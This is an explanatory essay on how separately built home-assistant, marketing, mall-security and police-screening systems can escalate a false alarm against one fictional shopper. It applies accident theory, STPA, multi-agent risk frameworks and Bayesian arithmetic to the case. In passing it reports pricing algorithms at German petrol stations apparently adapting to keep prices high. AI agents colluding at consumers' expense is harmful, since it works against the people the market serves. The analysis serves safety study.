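# When Home, Shop, Marketing and Security Systems Act on the Same Person: Coordination Failures and Accountability

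## A worked scenario: four automated systems and one shopper

Automated systems in homes, shops, advertising and policing collect data about individuals and act on it, often within seconds. Different companies and agencies build these systems for separate purposes. Where the systems share data, an alarm in one becomes an input to the next, and a person can be harmed even though nobody intended it and no single system malfunctioned. The questions here are how that happens, how often, and who is accountable.

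Some of the systems are AI agents, meaning software that chooses and takes actions to pursue a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reserves the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. It also notes that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another in use. Such tests will not find faults in how two systems interact.

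### Lena's morning

Lena and her city are fictional, and her morning is designed so that each of four systems does roughly what its owner bought it to do.

At 08:10 on the shopper's day off, her home AI, a household assistant connected to sensors in her flat, records that she has gone a second night without sleep. It posts a "welfare concern" to a feed that other systems can read. This is a flag, a system's record that a person may be dangerous or in danger. At 08:40 a marketing system sends her a discount on kitchen knives based on her browsing history. She buys a set to collect at a mall.

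At 11:05 the mall's security system detects Lena on camera, pacing near an exit with a bag. It combines the footage with the purchase and the welfare concern, and raises its own flag for a possible armed person in distress. That flag goes to national-security screening, which is an escalation (the passing of a flag to a system or body with stronger powers to act). At 11:07 Lena tells the home AI over her phone that she is fine, and it withdraws its concern. This cancellation (a later message that takes back a flag) reaches no other system or person. At 11:09 the screening system adds location data from advertising, of the sort traded by data brokers (companies that buy, combine and sell personal data). Lena works next door to a government building, so the data place her near it every working day. Armed police set out for the mall.

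| System | Goal | Data | Powers | Whose costs it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home AI | Lena's health and safety | Sleep, movement and speech at home | Talks to Lena; posts and cancels flags | Lena's |
| Marketing system | Sales | Browsing and purchase history | Sends offers, sets discounts | The retailer's |
| Mall security | No violence on the premises | Cameras, collection records, the shared feed | Alerts guards; escalates flags | The mall owner's, and visitors' as a group |
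| National-security screening | No attack on a government site | Flags from elsewhere, advertising location data | Sends armed police | The public's and the agency's, if an attack succeeds |

The last column explains most of the escalation. A missed alarm (a real danger that nobody flagged, or that somebody flagged but did not pass on) could be ruinous for the mall and the screening agency. A false alarm, a flag on a person who is neither dangerous nor in danger, does them little harm because Lena bears most of it. Considering only its own interests, each has good reason to pass on a weak flag and leave the next recipient to assess it.

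Every item in Lena's file is true. She slept badly, bought knives, paced, and spends her days beside a government building. But two of the items changed meaning as they passed between systems. The home AI raised the welfare concern so that she could get help, but at the mall it was treated as a reason to fear her. One system offered her a discount on knives that morning, which is why she bought them, and another then read the purchase as a sign of intent. The chance that someone with such a file is dangerous also depends heavily on how rare dangerous people are, which the file doesn't include.

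A guard may review the mall's alert, and a dispatcher may review the request for police. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, weakens both reviews. It probably weakens the dispatcher's more, because by then the outputs of two systems seem to agree.

Lena's case is a coordination failure, meaning a harmful outcome that comes from how systems interact, even if each works as designed. A feed that spreads concerns but not their cancellation is a bad product, but the defect is in the connection between the systems, so none of the four operators would find it by testing its own. A better feed would not fully solve the problem, because the mall's flag rests on the camera and the purchase as well as on the welfare concern. A cancellation that arrived would weaken that flag but not remove it, unless somebody had written a rule for flags built on other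 flags. The closest real case, at Kenwood High School in 2025, also involved a cancelled alert, and the police still came.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Lena's morning doesn't fit cleanly into any of the three resulting types.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal, meaning that they have identical preferences over outcomes. Rivals for the same prize do not share a goal in this sense, because each prefers a different winner. To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Paired in simulation, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40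 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without the special training. Because the experimenters chose conventions that clash, the result is not an estimate of how often such failures happen on real roads, but it does show that a shared goal is not enough to ensure coordination.

On the strict reading, Lena's four systems cannot miscoordinate, because they have different goals. Hammond and colleagues also allow a looser reading, which includes cases with a large common interest, such as two self-driving cars that would both lose far more from a collision than either could gain from risky overtaking. The lost cancellation comes close to such a case. The maker of the home AI, the mall and the police would presumably all prefer that an armed team not confront a tired woman with a box of knives, and the message that might have prevented it existed two minutes before the dispatch. The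 marketing system falls outside even the looser reading, because its goal does not depend on what happens at the mall.

Conflict seems the better candidate, since it covers agents whose goals differ without being completely opposed. The term is broader here than in everyday use. It includes any outcome in such a setting that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some agent could do better without any other doing worse. A standard example is a shared resource that everyone overuses. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which language models managed fisheries, pastures and pollution, and even the best models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

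Applying the definition to Lena's case means comparing two rules. Under the first, police go out even if the home AI cancels its flag. Under the second, the cancellation is attached to every flag based on the original and stops the dispatch. The home AI does better under the second rule, the marketing system is unaffected, and the mall probably gains, because armed police empty a shopping floor. The screening system also gains if its operators penalize false alarms heavily enough. All the systems then do at least as well under the second rule, and the first is a conflict in the defined sense. But if the operators score the screening system only on missed attacks, it does slightly worse under the second rule, because a dangerous person could also tell her home AI that she is fine. The first rule may then be on the Pareto frontier, in which case it does not meet the definition of a conflict.

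This awkward result arises because the frontier includes only the agents' goals. Lena is not one of the agents, and her interests enter only through the home AI, which has no power over the police. The definition of "coordination failure" given above avoids this problem because it covers harm from the interaction to anyone, inside the system or outside it.

Collusion, the remaining type, is unwanted cooperation, usually secret and at a third party's expense. Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% where two stations faced each other and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally, which suggests that the algorithms had adapted to keep prices up. Lena's systems differ because they exchange data openly, through connections their owners set up, and nobody was relying on them to compete. A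 privacy advocate might still call this collusion, because the definition also covers undesirable cooperation between agents with complementary interests, and Lena could reasonably hold that her sleep and shopping data should never have been combined in one file. Her complaint is legitimate, but it should be directed at the people who agreed to share the feed, and calling it collusion between machines would excuse them.

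Much of the trouble at 11:07 can be explained without reference to the systems' goals. Alongside the three types of failure, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that operate largely regardless of the agents' goals, and they include failures from incompetence or vulnerability there too. Two of the seven describe the missing cancellation well. One is information asymmetry, where the parties to a joint action have different information, sometimes only because a decision is due before the information can be shared. The other is the network effect, which includes the spread of errors from one system to the next. One remedy they discuss is infrastructure for undoing an agent's actions. A cancellation is a modest form of undoing, and it works only if it reaches every system that has acted on the flag.

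### The dark scenarios of the SWAMI project

Lena's scenario has predecessors in research on "ambient intelligence", the idea of homes and public places full of small networked sensors that adjust to the people in them. European research money went into this idea in the early 2000s. Most of the published scenarios were cheerful, but the project Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence (SWAMI) set out to write gloomy ones. According to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's project record, *Safeguards in a world of AMbient Intelligence*, the European Commission funded the project, which ran from February 2005 to July 2006. The scenarios came out as a book chapter in 2008.

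*Personal data protection vital to future civil liberties*, an article from CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, summarises the four scenarios: a family at home and at work, a coach crash after a hacker turns all the traffic lights green, a data company that tries to hide a theft, and a television programme about a society that has come to depend on the sensors. The family scenario is the one relevant to Lena.

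Ahonen and colleagues (2008), in *Dark scenarios*, call them the Sebastianis. Paul, who works for a security firm, gets an intruder alarm from his house and cannot see the live cameras. He has to call the police himself, because the automatic calls produced so many false alarms that the practice ended. Meanwhile the police have asked his employer for all its data on him, since he seems to match a criminal profile. The request is informal and the match is wrong, but his boss drops his promotion until the matter is clear. The intruder alarm turns out to be the work of blackmailers who have locked up the house systems. (His teenage son is in the study all the while, gambling with Paul's money after fooling the iris scanner with a print-out.)

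His wife Maruja has asked a shopping assistant for a "really funny" present for a friend. Its suggestion, an advertisement for a sex-related product, appears on the big screen while she is presenting to a client, and she can't regain her concentration. Software writes the minutes from the audio alone. Her boss reads them the next day and sees that the presentation went badly but not why, so she will probably lose her bonus. At lunch she walks through a park in a blouse borrowed from her friend Claire. A gang reads the radio tag in the blouse, hacks the shop's customer database, and finds that the buyer is well off and lives alone. They assume Maruja is the buyer and break into the buyer's flat. Claire is at home, and one of them punches her in the face.

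The blouse is the chapter's closest parallel to Lena's file. The tag was genuine, the shop's record was correct and Claire did live alone, but the conclusion was false because the blouse had changed hands. The minutes resemble the lost cancellation because the fact that would have explained everything was in a form the next system did not process. In their legal analysis, Ahonen and colleagues discuss a proposed European rule under which a correction to Paul's police file would have to go to third parties who had received the data, such as his employer. The equivalent here would be sending the cancellation to the systems that had received the flag.

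The resemblance is limited because thieves, blackmailers and a bored teenager cause much of the Sebastianis' trouble, and the systems around them mostly fail one at a time. No flag passes from a household device to armed police. The chapter is good precedent for the method and for individual steps in Lena's scenario, but weak precedent for the full sequence.

The partners developed the stories carefully. They reviewed existing projects and scenarios, held a workshop on threats with outside experts, and agreed on the outlines in a workshop of their own. Each script then had to pass a "technology check" on whether its devices were probable and a "reality check" on whether the press had reported anything similar. For the police interest in Paul, they could cite a September 2005 Wired News story headlined "Nun Terrorized by Terror Watch". They then analysed each script in the same seven steps: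 framing, technologies, applications, drivers, issues, legal position, and a conclusion about how likely the scenario was and what to do about it. A second workshop of experts commented on the results.

Such checks make a scenario plausible link by link. If every link has a real counterpart, the story shows that the harm is possible without anyone intending it or any system breaking down, and a designer who disagrees has to say which link would fail. The scenario also allows a crude experiment, which is to remove one link and see what is left. Without the discount, the mall has only a restless woman with a bag, and without the advertising data, the screening system has only an ordinary alert from a shopping centre. *Safeguards in a world of ambient intelligence* (2006), a conference paper on the project, claims about as much for the dark scenarios, describing them as a tool for illustrating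 risks whose threats are "yet to be defined".

We can't tell from the scenario how often such a chain of events would occur. The writer of a scenario knows the ending and chooses details that lead to it, and each added detail makes the whole less likely. If five links are independent and each holds half the time, all five hold together only one time in 32. But even a rare chain can occur often in a large population. If the chance were one in a million per person per day, it would happen about three times a day in a city of three million. The true chance could be near one in a million, or a thousand times smaller.

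The benefits of these systems are just as uncertain. David Wright, who spoke for the SWAMI partners in the CORDIS article, said that most people will give up some privacy for security, and asked whether they were actually any more secure afterwards. We cannot answer his question from Lena's morning, because the scenario includes no one whom the same four systems protected.

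## Accident theory: why systems that each work can fail together

Safety researchers have studied failures like Lena's since the 1980s. The founding book, *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, starts from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the command to close it had been sent. Many people blamed the staff. Perrow concluded, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

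### Perrow's two axes

Perrow explains these failures by two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand, often because one part serves several functions or operators have only indirect readings. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where a stopped station holds up the next one and everybody can see why. A tightly coupled system has little slack, with steps that follow quickly in a fixed order and no way to pause the process or substitute one step for another. Perrow classed dams as tightly coupled but linear, universities as complex but loosely coupled, and nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled.

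In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the effects spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident. He meant that the design makes such accidents inevitable sooner or later, however good the managers are, not that they are frequent. One reason was that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need drilled procedures and central command, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both. Where an accident could be catastrophic, he wanted society to consider radically redesigning the technology or giving it up.

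Engineers usually respond to a fault by adding a backup or an alarm, but each addition is another part that can interact with the rest. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software in case one went wrong. Every software problem in flight testing came from the code that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. The political scientist Scott Sagan has also described how people take less care when they expect someone else to catch a mistake, and how managers may use the extra safety margin to run the system faster.

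The shared feed in Lena's city is a safety device of this kind. It is meant to keep people in trouble from going unnoticed, but it also gave the mall its only information about how badly Lena had slept.

The scenario is clearly complex on Perrow's first axis. The retailer treats the knife purchase as a sale, while the mall treats it as possible evidence of a weapon, and nobody can see all four systems at once. Its coupling, the second axis, changes during the morning. The coupling is loose at first, with nearly three hours between the welfare concern and the mall's flag, and tight for the next four minutes. It then loosens somewhat while the police drive to the mall, because someone could still phone a guard or ask Lena a question before anyone draws a weapon. The operators chose this pace, whereas physics sets the pace in a reactor. They could add a delay between flag and dispatch far more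 easily than they could make the interactions simple, although people would die because of the delay if the shopper really were about to attack.

Perrow's theory doesn't fit the scenario exactly. He defined a normal accident as an unexpected interaction of several failures, but nothing in Lena's case fails in the ordinary sense, unless the lost cancellation counts. His argument for abandoning technologies that can cause catastrophes also doesn't apply directly, because the worst outcome here is a few deaths.

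### Objections and the high-reliability reply

Critics argue that the theory is hard to test. Perrow rated systems by judgement, without a measure of complexity or coupling, and both are easy to find after an accident. Predicting that an accident will happen "eventually" also sets no deadline, so years without one never count against the theory. Defenders can answer that it also makes comparative predictions. If engineers loosen the coupling in one of two otherwise similar systems, that system should have fewer accidents of this type. Sagan came closest to a test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He found many, including some in which safety measures had added to the danger, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better than its rival did. But none led to an accidental nuclear war, which the rival school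 can cite as evidence for its own theory.

That rival school began at Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They called these high-reliability organisations because each ran hazardous, complex operations with very few serious accidents. Staff trained constantly, reported small errors promptly and treated those errors as symptoms of larger problems. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. If that is right, it answers Perrow's point about organisation, since a carrier can follow strict hierarchy on a quiet day and drop it in a crisis.

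The high-reliability school chose its cases for their success. Roberts proposed asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically and did not. If the answer was tens of thousands, the organisation counted as highly reliable. Such a sample cannot show that the organisations' shared habits caused their success, because others with the same habits may have failed and been left out of the sample.

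Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, make a different criticism, that key concepts in this debate are ambiguous and that reliability is confused with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable parts can still be unsafe and hurt people. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give a harmless example from the coast of Washington State. A car rental company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the cars moved with their engines off and were disabled. Every device had worked as specified, but the disabled cars blocked the ferry system until enough tow trucks arrived. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, therefore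 argue that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

High-reliability practices assume that there is an organisation to adopt them, and for Lena that assumption matters more than the dispute. An aircraft carrier has a captain and a common training programme, and the crew shares the ship's fate. The maker of the home AI, the mall and the police have none of this in common. Nor can a company's authority pass to someone outside it who knows more, whether that person works for another company or is, as in this case, Lena herself.

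### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looks at the same features as Perrow but is more confident that engineers can manage them. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from a criticism of the traditional method, in which analysts study each part of a system separately and combine the results. That method is sound when parts behave the same way alone as they do together and have no feedback loops or indirect effects on one another. The rental cars did not meet that condition. STAMP therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, and an accident as a loss of control over that property. The designer's task is to state the limits on the system's behaviour and make sure that someone or something enforces them.

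The basic unit of the model is a control loop, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller can be software, a person or an agency. It chooses commands using a set of rules and a process model, which is its current picture of the process. An air traffic controller, for example, uses a picture that includes the positions of the aircraft to instruct pilots and keep planes a minimum distance apart. If the picture is wrong, even perfect rules can produce dangerous commands.

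Two controllers that each work correctly can still come into conflict. Suppose both act on the same process, each with its own source of feedback, and at first they have the same information about it. The process then changes, but only one of them receives feedback about the change. Each issues the command that its rules prescribe for the information it has, and the commands now conflict, even if the two sets of rules are identical. Neither controller can detect the conflict without information about the other. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers sometimes leave two controllers unconnected on purpose, for instance so that any operator can abort a dangerous operation without asking permission. But each may then assume the other has dealt with a problem. Putting one controller above the other makes responsibilities clearer, but it can slow the response.

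At 11:07 the home AI changed its assessment of Lena to "fine" and withdrew its concern, while the mall's system still assessed her as "possibly armed and in distress" and kept its flag. Each acted correctly given its own assessment. The home AI also had a flaw that the handbook lists as common: it assumed that an earlier command had taken effect. It carried on as though everyone had received the cancellation, without confirmation that anyone had.

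STAMP includes a method for finding such problems in advance, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them, then maps the control loops, then looks for commands that could be unsafe, and finally works out why a controller might issue them or why a safe command might not take effect. Leveson and Thomas's handbook and Thomas's MIT course slides, *STPA Introduction* (2020), use the same four categories for the third step. The table applies them to the handbook's main example, an automatic brake controller on an airliner, and to the dispatch of police in Lena's case.

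| Kind of unsafe control action | Automatic brakes on an airliner | Armed police at the mall |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking after landing | Nobody sends police although a shopper is about to attack |
| Given when unsafe | Braking during a normal take-off | Police go to a shopper who is no danger |
| Wrong time or order | Braking starts too late after touchdown | Police set out before anyone checks whether the flags still stand |
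| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Officers go on treating the shopper as armed after a search finds nothing |

The last category applies only to actions that have a duration. The handbook claims that the four categories are provably complete. Sending an armed team where one officer would do is an error of amount, which the handbook puts in the second category along with errors of direction.

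Leveson also writes in the handbook that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. Leveson invented STPA, and the comparisons she cites are presentations at MIT's workshops on her methods. Finding more scenarios is useful to a designer, but it isn't evidence that STPA leads to fewer accidents.

### A short STPA of Lena's morning

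The losses to prevent are death or injury, and the detention of someone who has done nothing. Two hazardous states could lead to them. In one, armed police confront a person on grounds that no longer hold. In the other, a person is about to attack and nobody responds. The analysis has to include both, because the surest way to avoid only the first is never to send the police.

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary of the system around whatever its designers can at least partly control. Nobody designed Lena's city, so applying this advice requires assuming an authority that can set rules for all four operators.

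The control structure has four columns, with commands running down and feedback running up:

- Lawmakers and agency heads set the rules for the screening system and the police dispatcher, who command the officers. The officers act on people at the mall.
- The mall's managers configure its security system, which directs the guards.
- The maker of the home AI sets its rules, and the home AI can only talk to Lena.
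- The retailer runs the marketing system, which influences what Lena buys.

All four columns end at the same woman, and the data each system collects about her rises through its own column as feedback. The welfare concern, the purchase record and the mall's flag travel sideways between columns and are not commands. The handbook illustrates the distinction with a pilot whose emergency declaration obliges air traffic control to respond but does not put the pilot in charge of it. The home AI has less influence than the pilot because it can set off a response but cannot call it off.

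The missing feedback path runs from Lena, through the home AI, to the mall's security system, the screening system and the dispatcher. A diagram would show an arrow leaving the home AI for the welfare concern, and no arrow for its cancellation. (There is also no arrow by which the mall could learn that a discount had prompted the purchase.)

The unsafe control action is then: the screening system sends armed police to the mall while the shopper is no danger to anyone. The handbook insists that this statement describe the true state of the world. The controller's mistaken picture belongs to the last step, as a cause. Here the picture could be out of date because nobody built a path for cancellations, or because the cancellation came too late. It could also have arrived on time in a form that the receiving system couldn't match to the mall's flag, or the rules could have given it no weight.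 Building the path would fix only the first of these. Three constraints cover them all:

1. Whoever cancels a flag must get the cancellation to every system and person holding that flag, or anything built on it, within a set number of seconds, and must receive confirmation.
2. A system that holds a flag built on a cancelled one must reassess it without the cancelled item before acting on it or passing it on.
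3. The dispatcher must not send armed police without checking that the flags behind the request still stand, unless there is direct evidence of violence, and must relay any later cancellation to officers already on their way.

Under these rules, the mall's system would have reassessed Lena at 11:07 based only on the footage and the knives. It might have sent a guard to speak to her. If it had still asked for police, the dispatcher would have learned at 11:09 that the report of distress was no longer valid. The second constraint requires reassessment rather than automatic deletion because a dangerous person can also convince a home AI that nothing is wrong. The third constraint has an exception to address the hazard of no response, since nobody should be checking a flag's status while a gunman is shooting.

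The first constraint is the hardest to meet, because the home AI cannot notify systems it has no record of. Every flag along the chain would need to carry its provenance, a record of where the information came from and what it was derived from. Perrow's warning about safety devices also applies, because a channel for cancellations is one. Someone holding Lena's phone, such as an abusive partner, could use the channel to send a false "I'm fine" to every system at once. Repeating the STPA with the channel in the diagram should reveal that danger. It would not settle whether the channel prevents more harm than it causes, because STPA covers worst cases and does not estimate how often they occur.

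### Who can act once systems cross organisations

Someone must have the power to impose the constraints. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines how that power weakens as AI agents start dealing with agents outside their own organisation. The report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, distinguishes three tiers by the minimum governance that interacting agents share.

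Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It can set the message formats, read all the logs and shut anything down. Under federated governance, several organisations work within agreed rules. Each controls only its own agents, and everything that passes between organisations depends on the agreement and on shared infrastructure. A flight from Sydney to Singapore works this way, with two national regulators and two air traffic control systems under one international framework. Open environments have no central authority, and safety depends on voluntary standards and each organisation's precautions.

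Several of the risk factors that Reid and colleagues associate with crossing an organisational boundary appear in Lena's case. One is opacity, meaning that neither side can inspect the other's systems and each side's logs stop at the boundary. Another is semantic divergence, in which two parties use the same term differently. In the report's example, a buyer and a supplier share a record of a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier plans to deliver 18 crates on 3 July. "Welfare concern" changed meaning between the home AI and the mall in the same way, and a standard message format would not have prevented it. A third factor is irreversibility, because once data have crossed the boundary, the sender cannot take them back alone. The available remedies rely on people or legal processes, which take longer than the two minutes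 the home AI had.

A city spans more than one tier and is best described as a weak federation with some nearly open links. The shared feed presumably has an operator and terms of use, which makes it federated, but only weakly if the terms cover posting a concern and not withdrawing it. The link between the mall and the police is probably federated too. The advertising data come from companies that may have no agreement with anyone else in the chain, so that link is close to an open environment.

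A single operator could make some of the repairs. The maker of the home AI could let a welfare concern expire after an hour, though this risks dropping a real one. The police could adopt most of the third constraint right away. The first constraint depends on the operator of the feed, who could refuse any flag that lacks a record of its origin and current status. Reid and colleagues list a similar control, taint tracing, which tags each item with its source and keeps the tag through every later stage. The participants would have to agree on what "welfare concern" means and test their systems together. The screening agency could decline to use advertising data, or lawmakers could forbid that use.

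Merging all four systems under one owner would move the city into the first tier and make the constraints much easier to impose. It would also give one company Lena's police file and data on her sleep, shopping and movements. The report mentions a more attractive precedent, a 2025 trial in which 13 banks in the Swift payments network improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

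Applying the framework to Lena's city means extending it beyond its stated scope. Reid and colleagues limit it to agents built on large language models, which plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat. Of the four systems in Lena's case, only the home AI is likely to be such an agent. The mall's cameras, the discount engine and the screening software could all be older technology. The report also focuses on interactions between agents rather than on people such as Lena, the guard and the dispatcher.

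Even so, the three risk factors apply here, because they come from the boundaries between organisations and not from language models. The problem between the rental company and the ferry operator arose at such a boundary, and the most advanced technology involved was an immobiliser. Other failures in the report do not apply, such as malicious instructions that spread between agents as text. In mid-2026 the businesses Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected language-model agents to one another deliberately, whereas older automated bidders for advertising space already compete in auctions that last milliseconds.

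## The arithmetic of a false alarm passed between systems

The STPA of Lena's morning shows how a weak flag can bring armed police to a mall, but not how likely a flagged person is to be dangerous. That depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of dangerous people among everyone a system watches. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous people the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless people it flags.

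Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 is dangerous, and that every system flags 90% of dangerous people and 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented. If one system checks each of a city's three million residents once, it flags 27 of the 30 dangerous people and about 30,000 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged resident is dangerous is therefore 27 in 30,027, or 0.09%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a head count, and its odds form makes further flags easy to add. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. The rule is:

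odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 90% / 1% = 90. The odds of danger are 1 to 99,999 before the flag and 90 to 99,999 after it, which is again a probability of about 0.09%. The flag makes danger 90 times as likely, but more than 99.9% of such flags are false alarms.

The score a system displays can hide this. Because real cases are rare, developers sometimes train detection software on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples. In a population where half the people are dangerous, the same flag would mean a 99% probability of danger. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for adjusting such a probability to the true base rate, which here lowers it from 99% to 0.09%. If the mall forwards the 99% unconverted, no one who receives it can tell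 from the number alone that it is wrong.

### Three flags, or one flag three times

Two flags are independent if having one makes the other no more likely, both among harmless people and among dangerous people. Each independent flag multiplies the odds of danger by another 90. Two flags raise the probability of danger to 7.5%, and three raise it to 88%. In the city of three million, about 22 dangerous people and 3 harmless ones would have all three flags.

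Suppose the second and third systems only repeat the first one's flag. A copy arrives whether or not the flagged person is dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The probability is still 0.09%, but all 30,000 harmless people now have three flags each. A dispatcher who treats the three flags as independent overstates the danger about a thousandfold.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose each later system copies an earlier flag with some fixed probability and otherwise checks independently.

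| Chance that a later system copies | Likelihood ratio of each later flag | Probability of danger after three flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 88% |
| 1% | 45 | 65% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 5.9% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.32% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.09% |

A harmless person with one flag gets a second flag by independent error only 1% of the time, so even a 1% chance of copying roughly doubles that risk. Testing each system separately would not reveal this, because each system in this model still flags 90% of dangerous people and 1% of harmless people overall, whatever the chance of copying.

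Flags can also depend on each other even when no system copies another's flag. Lena's sleepless night causes both the welfare concern and the pacing on camera. If the camera system flags 10% of harmless people who have slept badly, instead of the usual 1%, its likelihood ratio for them is only 9. The two flags together then give a probability of 0.8% instead of 7.5%.

A single program can make the same mistake. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat every attribute of a case as independent, tend to rank cases correctly but usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Such a score may help a guard decide whom to look at first, but it is a poor basis for sending armed police.

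### Data incest and covariance intersection

Engineers who build sensor networks call this error double counting or data incest. Julier and Uhlmann describe a military example in *Method and apparatus for fusing signals with partially known independent error components*, a patent granted in 2004. One node in a network analyses reconnaissance photographs and reports an ambiguous feature. A second node, which estimates troop positions, lists a tank battalion as one possible explanation and sends a low-confidence warning. The warning returns to the first node in altered form. Software there checks the photographs, finds the same feature, treats it as independent confirmation and reports a battalion with high confidence. The second node then calls for an aggressive response, although the only evidence is one feature in a photograph.

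Lena's chain has no loop like this, but one extra link would be enough to count the welfare concern twice. If the screening system also subscribed to the shared feed, it would receive the concern both directly and as part of the mall's flag. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) describes the general form of this error, in which a node multiplies the probabilities it receives as though they were independent and then rescales the result.

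One way to correct the double counting is to divide out the shared evidence. If the welfare concern has a likelihood ratio of 90 and the mall's flag combines it with an independent camera flag for a ratio of 8,100, the screening system should multiply the two ratios and then divide by 90. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) gives the example of a five-node network in which node 5 adds the estimates from nodes 3 and 4, then subtracts those from nodes 1 and 2, which nodes 3 and 4 already include. Without the link from node 2 to node 5, node 5 cannot remove the shared information exactly. Acting on Lena's cancellation likewise means dividing the mall's flag by 90, which requires a record of what went into the flag.

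Exact bookkeeping works in some network layouts. Julier's lecture slides, *Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion*, list several, including a network where every node broadcasts to every other, a hierarchy whose master node subtracts what it sent out earlier, and a tree with a single path between any two nodes. The first needs a great many links, the second fails if the master fails, and the third has no spare route. In a network with arbitrary loops, no method that relies only on local information gives estimates that are both consistent and optimal. If companies in a city connect their systems as they please, the resulting network is likely to have loops.

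Julier and Uhlmann's alternative, which they published in 1997, is covariance intersection. It combines estimates safely when nobody knows how far their errors are correlated. Take two estimates of a phone's position along a street, with error variances (average squared errors) A and B. If the errors are independent, the variance C of the best combined estimate satisfies:

1/C = 1/A + 1/B

Covariance intersection uses weights instead:

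1/C = w/A + (1 − w)/B

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and the engineer usually chooses it to minimize C. If A and B are both 1, the first formula gives a variance of ½, an apparent gain in precision. The second gives 1 for any w, which is correct if one estimate is a copy of the other. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) explain in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* that the method never understates the error, whatever the correlation, as long as the original estimates do not understate theirs.

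The method gains precision when the sources supply different information. Suppose one estimate of the phone's position is accurate to 1 metre north–south and 10 metres east–west, and another has these figures reversed. Covariance intersection combines them into an estimate accurate to about 1.4 metres in both directions, compared with 1 metre if the errors were known to be independent. Forsling and colleagues point out that there is almost no gain when the two estimates are alike.

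A flag concerns a yes-or-no question, and Julier's slides give a related rule for such questions, the weighted geometric mean. The recipient raises each system's odds to a power, with the powers adding up to 1, and multiplies the results. If three systems each report 0.09%, the combined figure is also 0.09%. That is correct if the flags are copies, but badly wrong if they are independent, because the true figure is then 88%. *State Estimation* (2026) identifies the same drawback in covariance intersection, which treats all sources as totally correlated and so cannot use any independent information they contain, a limitation that would cause missed alarms in a security system.

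Julier and Uhlmann's patent covers a compromise called split covariance intersection. Each sender divides its error into a part it knows to be independent and a part that other sources may share, and the recipient treats only the second part cautiously. The recipient could then give full weight to the mall's own footage and discount whatever came from the feed. Measuring the dependence would be better still, for example by counting how often two systems flag the same harmless person. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) notes that covariance intersection loses precision because the correlation is unknown.

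### The escalation threshold

At 0.09%, a flagged person is almost certainly harmless. A system that forwards the flag anyway may still be serving its owner well. Let p be the probability that the person is dangerous, C_miss the cost of holding back a flag on a dangerous person, and C_false the cost of forwarding one on a harmless person. Holding the flag back has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and forwarding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Forwarding is cheaper when:

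p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan derives a more general version that also includes the costs of correct decisions. He adds that acting on the less likely possibility can be rational, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

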